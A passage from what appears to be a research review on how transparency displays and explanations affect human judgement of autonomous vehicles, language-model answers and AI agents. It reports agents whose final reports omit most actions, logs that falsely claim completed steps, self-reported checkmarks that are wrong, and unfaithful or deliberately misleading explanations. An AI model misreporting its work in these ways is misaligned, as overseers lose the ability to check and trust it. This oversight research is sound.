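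In six of the 17 experiments, people only watched the machine, and the benefits of transparency were unclear. Researchers also have little performance to measure when participants only watch. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and some papers reported so few statistics that the reviewers could not pool the results.

In a later experiment, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 trained ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload.

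### Messages that explain a car's actions

Drivers have less time to read a display than people choosing between mission plans, so Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested spoken messages in *Why did my car just do that?*, with 64 students in a driving simulator. The car braked by itself when debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared. A voice told some students what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), some why ("Obstacle ahead") and some both, while a fourth group heard no message.

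Students who heard only what the car was doing went over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for students who heard both what it was doing and why. Koo and colleagues think that hearing only the action made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. As with cognitive forcing, the version that worked best was also the least liked. Students who heard both parts drove most safely but had the most negative feelings, and drivers preferred to hear only the reason.

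However, only one of six driving measures differed significantly, and each group had 16 students. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing nothing. The experiment supports the claim that an announcement without a reason can do harm more strongly than the claim that a reason makes people drive more safely.

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of wrong explanations by showing 232 people simulated rides in which the car always drove correctly. Each person saw nine situations in three versions. The first version gave an accurate explanation, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second gave a wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. The third also misstated the action, such as announcing a merge to the right while the car was braking.

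| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Comfort with relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the car's driving even when the driving was identical. This reaction is reasonable if the explanations reflect what the car perceives, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a worse mistake at the next junction. If a separate program writes the explanations, the same error is only weak evidence about the driving. Passengers can't tell which kind of system they have, so an explanation that doesn't reflect what the car perceives could make them distrust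 a safe car.

Unlike the participants who accepted an algorithm's contradictory charts about job applicants, people in this study clearly noticed the errors. They could see the pedestrian for themselves. The design also made the errors conspicuous, since two-thirds of the explanations were wrong and everyone also saw a correct explanation of each situation. Errors in real use would be rarer and easier to miss. The answers about reliance were stated preferences, since nobody could take the wheel.

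In *Why Not Explain?*, a study with 101 people, explanations that gave causes improved people's understanding and performance when they assessed driving events, but did not directly raise their trust in the car.

### Showing what the car has recognised

A car can colour a pedestrian on the windscreen instead of describing the pedestrian in words. Colley, Eder and colleagues tested such overlays in two online studies. The first used a simulated ride in which the colouring was perfect. The second used footage of a real drive through Ulm, Germany, coloured by an actual recognition model. The colours flickered where recognition was unstable, and the researchers kept the flicker to convey uncertainty.

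On the real footage, the 41 participants' average SART score rose from 16.6 without the overlay to 21.0 with it, while trust stayed about the same (3.31 and 3.32). One participant wrote, "The visualization made me realize, how bad the recognition still works." Others seem to have concluded the opposite, because on average participants rated the car's recognition as better when they could see the overlay, even though it flickered.

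SART ratings can't show whether people understood the car better or only felt that they did. The simulated ride included one factual question, which was how far away the car recognised objects. The correct answer was 35 metres, and participants' guesses averaged about 30 metres for moving objects and 35 for fixed ones. No version of the display made a significant difference to the guesses. This question tests observability more directly than the ratings do, though it covers only one fact about the car.

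In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) found that people liked displays of the car's predictions least, and that people who disliked a display also thought less of the car's abilities. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which showing the car's own planned path increased trust, while showing other road users' predicted paths increased cognitive load. A busy street has many road users, so their predicted paths quickly fill the screen.

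Having a display may matter more than which design it uses. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) compared four designs in virtual reality. All four increased trust and perceived safety compared with no display, but they hardly differed from one another. With only 20 participants, the study could easily have missed moderate differences between the designs.

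First impressions may also fade. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch real driving footage every morning and evening for three days. Overlays showed what a model had recognised and whether it expected pedestrians to cross, including its mistakes.

| Average rating | Day 1 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
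| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.92 |
| Predictability (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 4.05 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 0.94 | 1.60 |

People's trust in the car rose over the three days, but their workload and self-reported awareness of the situation (SART scores) did not change. Nobody watched the rides without overlays, so trust may have risen simply because people got used to the car. The study also assumed a car that never needs a human to take over. Feeling safe may well benefit passengers in such a car, but it could make a driver who must be ready to intervene less watchful.

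### An X-ray view of a building

Augmented reality adds computer images to a person's view of the real world, so it can place information where it applies. Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, expected this to help people judge an AI's advice. Their 32 participants stood in a two-floor building wearing a headset and had 20 seconds to decide which of four coffee machines would serve them soonest, given the walk and the queue. The headset showed either a flat map or an "X-ray" view of the machines and queues behind the walls.

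In half of the trials, an AI also recommended a machine. The AI gave no reasons, so the experiment tests how to display a situation rather than how to explain a recommendation. Of every eight recommendations, five were for the best machine, two were for a mediocre one and one was for the worst. Participants scored 1 for choosing the best machine, 0.5 for a mediocre one and 0 for the worst.

| | Flat map | X-ray view |
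|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Median score with AI | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Flawed recommendations accepted, out of three | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Recommendations rejected for a worse machine, out of eight | 0.84 | 1.63 |

People accepted about half of the flawed recommendations with the X-ray view and a quarter with the map. With the X-ray view, they also rejected advice in favor of a worse option about twice as often. Liu and colleagues stress the overreliance, but the errors in both directions suggest that people had trouble judging the options themselves. Their scores when they worked without the AI also support this interpretation. In interviews, participants said that a machine behind a wall looked close even when the route to it was long, and that the figures in a queue hid one another.

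The X-ray view also changed how people used the AI. With the map, 22 of the 32 usually chose for themselves before checking the recommendation, but with the X-ray view they often started from the recommendation. Some said they trusted the X-ray view more because it looked realistic in the room. They were equally confident with both displays, so they had little sense of doing worse. However, people more often pointed correctly to where their chosen machine was when they used the X-ray view, so it might suit a firefighter who has already picked an exit and needs to find it.

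### Whether live displays work better

Experiments in which operators choose between plans have produced results more favourable to explanations than most experiments on static decisions. The car studies are harder to compare because most measure how people feel about a car, not whether they can tell when it is wrong.

The most convincing reason for the operators' success is that they can check the display against a mission order or the scene in front of them. Jansen and colleagues cite a study in which a display of detected vehicles built trust only when people could check it against the road. Transparent displays also often give operators facts that the comparison group never sees, such as a drone's fuel or expected arrival time. Guo and colleagues' proof that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from explanations therefore does not apply to these operators.

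Continuous feedback should also help, since people can soon see when a projection is wrong, but these experiments rarely separate its effect from that of the added information. Training explains less than one might expect, because 12 of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used non-experts, mostly students and local residents.

Trained operators may check less when a display looks thorough. In one of the reviewed experiments, airline pilots judged whether proposed diversions to other airports were valid, and they verified the plans less when the system was more transparent. Checking less saves time if the display already shows what the pilots need to know, but it is dangerous if the display omits a fault. To distinguish between these cases, researchers need to include faults that the display does not reveal and see whether operators still catch them.

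There is little evidence from real roads. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* cites research in real vehicles, where displaying detected objects and the planned path improved usefulness and user experience. These results are a reason for manufacturers to install the displays, but they don't show that a driver would notice in time that the car had failed to detect a cyclist.

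## Experiments on written explanations from language models

A driver can compare a car's display with the road, but someone who asks a chatbot a question often has only its written answer and reasons. Language models write fluent reasons for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. Researchers have therefore tested whether readers can use the reasons to spot wrong answers, and whether layout, wording and sources make a difference.

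### What readers see

Four kinds of text commonly accompany an answer.

| Text | How it arises | Why it may not reflect what produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model writes it before it answers | Something the trace does not mention can decide the answer |
| Summary of the trace | A model shortens the trace | It has the gaps of the trace and may add others |
| Justification | A model writes it once the answer exists | The writer may know only the question and the answer |
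| Sources | The system lists web pages or shows documents | The answer may not come from them, or may contradict them |

Reasoning traces are not always faithful, according to several studies cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). There is still more reason to expect faithfulness from a trace than from other explanations, because the model computes its answer from the trace as well as from the question. The paper also cites evidence that a model can answer correctly even when its trace makes no sense to a human reader, and that the correctness of the trace is only loosely correlated with the correctness of the answer. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary instead of the full trace.

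Readers have difficulty telling unfaithful explanations from genuine ones. Palod and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time found responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. Specialists have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework for checking whether existing measures of a trace's faithfulness are reliable.

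An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A reader who finds an arithmetic error in a reasoning trace has a reason to check the answer, whether or not the error affected it. Most experiments therefore test only whether explanations help people judge answers. Faithfulness matters more when the reader needs to know what a system did, as with an agent's action trace.

### Science problems that readers could not solve

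Palod and colleagues studied people who could follow a scientific argument but probably couldn't work out the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full reasoning traces are available. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, on top of a $3 fee.

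The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw R1's full trace. A third saw a summary of the trace, written by a second model in under 250 words. The other two groups saw a justification written by another model, which argued that the answer was correct for one group and gave arguments for and against it for the other. The last column of the table gives the sensitivity d′, calculated from the acceptance rates.

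| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

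Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they lead people to accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. The counts do not support this conclusion for reasoning traces. People who saw a trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, as would be expected if the traces were informative. (Another table in the paper implies slightly different rates, with acceptance rising from 61% to 76% for right answers and from 53% to 55% for wrong ones.) The conclusion fits one-sided justifications a little better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by four points with those.

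However, the sample is too small to show that traces are informative. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. If these were independent, the 95% interval for the effect of a trace would run from about +2 to +28 points for right answers and from about −14 to +14 for wrong ones. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each person contributed eight judgements. A trace could therefore have made people accept noticeably more wrong answers without the experiment detecting it. The paper's regressions don't help, because they compare each condition with the arguments for and against, and never a trace with the answer alone.

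Palod and colleagues also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw no explanation (47%), compared with 42% with a trace, 44% with a summary or a one-sided justification, and 41% with arguments for and against. They nevertheless state that traces and justifications increased false trust.

### Arguments for and against

The experiment's strongest result is that when the AI was wrong, the odds that people accepted its answer were 1.7 times higher if they saw arguments only for the answer than if they saw arguments on both sides (p = 0.017). People who saw both sides also judged answers more accurately than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.032). These results do not clearly support the stronger claim by Palod and colleagues that the two-sided version was the only one that genuinely helped people distinguish right answers from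 wrong ones. People's accuracy was almost identical with the two-sided version and the full trace, and the difference between the two in accepted wrong answers could easily be chance (p = 0.14).

Whether a trace or arguments on both sides would help people more depends on how often the model is right. If it were right nine times in ten and people still accepted answers at the same rates, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with a trace and 66% with arguments on both sides. Arguments on both sides work better when the model is usually wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

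It is also unclear why the arguments against an answer helped. In the paper's example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, so the writer of the opposing arguments had no real mistake to point to and instead listed slips that someone could have made, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting to halve the result. Such a list doesn't show a reader whether R1 made any of these slips. It may have made people more cautious, but then they should also have accepted fewer right answers than people who saw no explanation, and they accepted slightly more.

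A more radical design, called evaluative AI, drops the recommendation and shows only the evidence for and against each possible answer. Palod and colleagues did not test this design, since all their participants saw R1's answer.

### When a trace seems helpful

A later analysis better supports calling traces persuasive. After judging each answer, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. People who had seen a trace said yes 57% of the time. The reported figures can be used to calculate how often they accepted answers when they said yes and when they said no.

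| Reader's opinion of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| It helped | 89% | 84% |
| It did not help | 53% | 22% |

When readers found a trace helpful, they accepted almost every answer. Nearly all their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from traces they found unhelpful. R1's traces often include fresh starts and doubts about particular steps, and a reader who gets lost in one may take the confusion as a warning. Palod and colleagues caution that better judgements after an unhelpful explanation don't show that the explanation was good. But a trace that puts people off a wrong answer is still of some use, and a tidier version might remove the warning. Consistent with this, d′ was lower with the summaries than with the full traces, but the difference was well within chance.

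A weakness of this analysis is that participants rated the trace after deciding whether to accept the answer, so some may have called the trace unhelpful because they had rejected the answer.

Participants rated the one-sided justifications highest and the actual traces lowest. They said that 83% of the justifications had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, but these texts contained no information about that. A different model had written them after receiving only the question, the answer and an instruction to explain why the answer was correct.

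The effect of a trace also seemed to depend on how familiar people were with the problem. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, 59% of judgements were correct with a trace and 47% without any explanation. Among people who said they knew the answer, 64% were correct with a trace and 80% without. Participants seldom said they knew the answer, so the second comparison is based on few judgements. If it is reliable, long traces may distract people who could have relied on their own knowledge.

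### The layout of the reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six layouts for a model's reasoning on 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research, using a different prompt for each layout. The researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six versions, then inserted a single mistake into some of the solutions.

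Each participant looked for errors in six versions of one problem. Pointing to the step with the inserted mistake counted as a success, and reporting an error in a correct solution counted as a false alarm.

| Layout | Preferred overall | Error located | False alarms | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.12 |
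| Majority answer from five attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.28 |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.08 |

The plain step-by-step version did best on every measure except overall preference. More people preferred the version that began with a plan, although they found little more than half of its errors. A plan may make a solution look organised but give the reader more text to search. Plain steps also did well in Spitzer and colleagues' study of radiologists, although the advice given with them was also better.

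The conflict between preference and performance is less clear than Lim and colleagues suggest. The most popular layout received 13 votes, and plain steps received 11. The series of smaller questions also received 11 and was nearly as good as plain steps for locating errors. Participants most often picked it as the best layout for locating errors, which was reasonable, though it also produced the most false alarms.

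The false alarm rates are the least certain of the results. Each person judged each layout only once in this task, sometimes with an error and sometimes without. The rates of 7.7% and 19.2% match 2 and 5 false alarms in 26 judgements, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The difference in the share of errors located, 95.5% versus 57.1%, is less likely to be.

The design also made errors easier to find than usual. Participants saw six versions of the same problem and could notice when one disagreed with the others, whereas a chatbot user normally sees only one. The inserted mistakes were wrong calculations or false premises, which a reader can point to. The researchers could not cleanly alter the factual questions in every layout, so only two of the six layouts contained errors in that kind of task.

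### Missing steps and confident wording

Many flaws in an argument are omissions, which are harder to point to than visible errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared the two in a study of moral judgements. They showed each of 800 online workers one case, with a picture, a short description, and an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and its explanation. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

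| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and inventions but missed most of the omissions. They could see a contradiction in the text, but could notice a missing step only if they knew what should have been there. The law students who approved a bail model when its explanation left out race and gender faced a more serious version of the same problem.

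Readers in Park and colleagues' study were fairly sceptical, although the paper warns of "blind trust". Average trust was below the middle of the scale even for sound explanations, and it was lower still for each kind of flawed explanation. People who noticed an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who overlooked one gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations. People thus lowered their trust when they saw a reason to, and misplaced trust came from overlooking errors. They would probably overlook errors more often in everyday use, because nobody asks chatbot users whether the reasoning contains an error.

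Trust and agreement with the verdict were closely correlated (r = 0.82). Moral verdicts can't be checked against an agreed correct answer, and someone who thinks the AI reached the wrong one has good reason to distrust it, so the correlation doesn't establish that people failed to consider the reasoning. It also can't show whether agreeing with a verdict made people read less carefully.

Omissions may be common in practice. Using GPT-5.2 as a judge, Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56% to 68% of explanations from six models that work with pictures and text. It is unclear how many of these are real faults, since any readable argument leaves out steps that its author considers obvious. When the researchers told a model to look specifically for omissions, it caught 90% of the omissions they had created but also flagged half of the sound explanations.

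The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations, changing individual words to make each one hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that").

| Tone | Readers who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

Readers reported fewer errors when the wording was confident, while their trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But the reporting rates seem to include sound explanations, because they average 46%, whereas readers reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones. Part of the drop may therefore have been in false alarms. The tone may have made readers more lenient towards all explanations without making them worse at telling sound ones from flawed ones. The effect was largest for missing steps, which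 suggests that at least part of it was harmful.

The effect of length is less clear. Park and colleagues cite research in which wordier explanations increased trust. In the science experiment, people who saw short summaries accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, than people who saw full traces, but the differences could be due to chance. A summary also removes the model's expressions of hesitation, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

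Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found in *When AI Persuades* that deliberately misleading explanations can keep trust high when answers are wrong.

### Sources that readers can check

Unlike reasons alone, sources give readers information from outside the model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and sources on general knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased appropriate reliance on right ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. This fits with readers being put off by R1's muddled traces, and it is a reason not to edit every inconsistency out of explanations.

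The sources in that study were unusually good. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers had vetted them for accuracy, so a wrong answer came with a link to a page that showed it was wrong. The researchers note that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help.

Participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues infer that the benefit may have come more from the named source's credibility than from its content. But credibility alone should make people accept wrong answers more often. If a quarter of readers followed a link and discovered the mistake, that alone could moderately reduce overreliance.

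Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. They showed 208 online workers eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's prediction, how certain the AI was, and two documents that participants could open on the same screen. Half of the predictions were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

One group saw only the verdict and the certainty score. The second also saw written reasons for the verdict. The third saw an explanation of the model's *uncertainty*, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim.

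| Explanation | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the predictions. In all three groups, the rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.0, well above anything in the science experiment. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the verification theory predicts this contrast, since the claims here were easier to check than an integral. For example, one claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The AI predicted "false" with only 31% certainty, and a participant who opened the first document found a fact-check that rejected the claim outright.

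Far fewer participants opened all the evidence when they had an explanation, apparently because they treated it as a summary. This saved effort without making their judgements measurably worse. Reading less could lead to worse judgements if an explanation misrepresented the documents, but the researchers had edited these explanations for quality. Some participants said that comparing an explanation with the evidence helped them spot errors in the AI's logic.

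Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more often than any other information. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't establish Warren and colleagues' conclusion that this access enabled people to evaluate the AI successfully whatever the explanation. A group without the evidence might have done much worse, or nearly as well by relying on the certainty score and their own knowledge.

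In early trials, the researchers asked people whether each *claim* was true, but participants read the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to turn attention back to the AI. When people have good evidence on the screen and time to read it, they may have little need for an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation.

Warren and colleagues hid the sources of the documents so that people's opinions of particular publishers would not affect the results. Participants wanted this information and tried to guess it from the style of the text. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although false claims can contain statistics too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so its correlations between trust and behaviour come from the same participants.

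### Which explanation experts follow

Users may also have to choose between AIs that disagree. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed this in a trivia tournament where 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents. In one part of the game, a team agreed on its own answer to a question. It then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer.

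| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The players alone | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| A perfect chooser between the two AIs | 77.6% |
| The players after seeing both AIs | 81.7% |

This is complementary performance, which few experiments with explanations have found. The players' skill probably made it possible, since people who know a subject can often recognise an answer they couldn't recall. When the players did not know the answer, they picked the right AI 83% of the time.

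Explanations may have contributed little to this. In recordings of the tournament, teams that reconsidered an answer mostly relied on agreement between the AIs (55% of decisions) or on their own knowledge (35%). They cited an explanation in 4% of decisions. However, players may respond to an explanation without mentioning it, and every team saw explanations, so there is no comparison group without them.

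To find out what made an explanation convincing, Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose its answer. Correct answers tended to come with explanations that showed a good understanding of the question (76% of answers classified correctly) and coherent reasoning (72%). More superficial features, such as the presence of quotations (70%) and similarity in wording or meaning, predicted the teams' choices. Like the fact-checkers who trusted statistics, these experienced players seem to have judged an explanation's quality by its form.

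Only one feature was among the best predictors of both: whether the explanation referred to specific evidence in the question. For example, one AI agreed with a team's answer and reported 95% confidence. The other disagreed with 80% confidence but tied its answer to the wording of the question. The players trusted that citation more and switched to the second AI's answer, which was right. Across the tournament, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues. But questions with clear clues may have been easier to reconsider. Showing that such references cause better decisions would require an experiment that adds or removes them at random.

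## Experiments on supervising AI agents through records of their actions

A chatbot's user has one answer to judge. An AI agent, such as a program that operates a web browser or edits code, may take dozens of steps before it answers, and a mistake in any of them may not be visible in the result. For example, if someone asks an agent for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit and gets back an address, they can't tell whether it is the cheapest without knowing whether the agent searched the right city, applied the student filter and sorted by price.

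### What an agent's interface shows

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system for supervising a web-using agent, has most of the usual displays. Before a run, the user can view and edit the agent's plan. During the run, the screen lists each action with a short description, groups the actions under summaries, and shows the browser live. Afterwards, the user can page through screenshots and read a final answer with an account of how the agent reached it.

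Software can log actions and take screenshots as they happen, but a language model writes the plan, the summaries and the final report, which can leave out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that agents' final reports in real coding sessions mentioned only about one action in eleven.

The full record has the opposite problem of including too much. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) marked the steps needed to check the answer in 96 runs by web agents. An average run had 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 were needed. The rest were page loads, scrolling, dead ends and failed attempts. Links to the visited pages are shorter, but the pages often open without the agent's filters and searches, which the user then has to recreate.

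Zhang and colleagues built a tool that picks out the important pages and reopens them with the filters in place. In a test with 14 people, it reduced the time and effort of checking, though this comparison covers only the tasks people completed correctly. The tool found 86% of the pages the researchers had marked as important, so a user who looks only at its selection could miss the page where the agent went wrong.

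### Small errors in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

The researchers first watched people use the existing system. Participants ran three tasks at once, since people who delegate work usually want to do something else meanwhile. The finished result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and ten of twelve to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

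The aquarium errors were small but changed the answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and one of them happened to be watching at that moment. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, although the cart in the browser held only two.

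Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several had doubts they didn't follow up. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The cost-benefit theory would predict this when checking means reading pages of text about a hypothetical outing. But everyone had the same display, so these failures can't show how much a better display would have helped.

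### Three shorter displays

The researchers then made three condensed displays by hand and asked 12 people to judge answers from finished runs. Eight of them had also taken part in the earlier study.

- The flowchart drew the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation display gave a short written justification, with phrases linked to screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, marked as met or not, and the assumptions the agent had made.

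The full trace was available with all three. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 s |
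| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Flowcharts may encourage this mistake. An agent can take sensible steps and still misread a price, and a flowchart makes it easy to see that the steps were sensible but hard to spot the misreading. A list of requirements directs attention to the answer instead.

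The ranking is still only tentative, because each display was tested on its own set of tasks. Only two tasks in each set had wrong answers, so one unusually obvious mistake could have put the specification ahead. People also spent about a third longer with the specification than with the flowchart, and they might have caught more errors with any display given that much time. On average they liked the specification best and the full trace least, but those who also ranked the displays by usefulness for checking put the full trace first.

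### Faster and more confident

For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant lines and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

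The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, a standardised mean difference. It divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual results, which puts seconds and ratings on the same scale. A correction makes it slightly smaller, because small samples tend to exaggerate:

g = [(new average − old average) / pooled standard deviation] × [1 − 3 / (4 × (n − 2) − 1)]

Here n is the total number of results in the two groups. When people caught a wrong answer, they took 270.8 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 229.6 with the new interface. These 26 judgements had a pooled standard deviation of 61.7 seconds, so g = (−41.2 / 61.7) × 0.97 = −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

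| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people caught an error (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

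With only 12 people, the intervals are very wide. The interval for time taken to catch errors ranges from a very large saving to a slight loss, so the saving may not be real. The interval for accuracy includes both a large improvement and moderate harm. Only the interval for the rise in confidence about missed errors excludes zero, and it does so narrowly, in a table with several other comparisons.

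Another reason for caution about the speed result is that it compares only the cases in which people caught an error. These cases may involve different people and different errors under the two interfaces, and random assignment does not ensure that they are comparable.

The counts behind the averages are more informative than g. They imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because people accepted two more right answers. With that interface, they were also more confident on average when they missed an error than when they caught one.

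The ticks beside the requirements may be responsible. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. An independent checker might remove some false ticks, but it would also make mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also point out that many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which could have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

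Some errors do not appear in any record of actions. Several participants wondered whether the agent had overlooked a better source, which a list of the sources it consulted cannot show. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Listing the agent's assumptions helps a little, because each one points to something the agent could have done differently.

### Looking things up faster

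Two other trace viewers produced clearer gains in speed. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about long runs in which an agent trained an image classifier or improved a prompt. Each person used AgentGUI for one run and the agent's standard dashboard for another. They took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One participant scored 50% with the dashboard, which accounts for part of the gap in accuracy.

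The quiz questions covered topics such as how the agent had divided its time and which files it had produced, and they showed participants where to look. The quiz is therefore a fair test of how quickly people can find a known kind of fact. But someone supervising a real run has to work out what to ask, and may look up every fact quickly without noticing that the classifier was trained on the wrong data.

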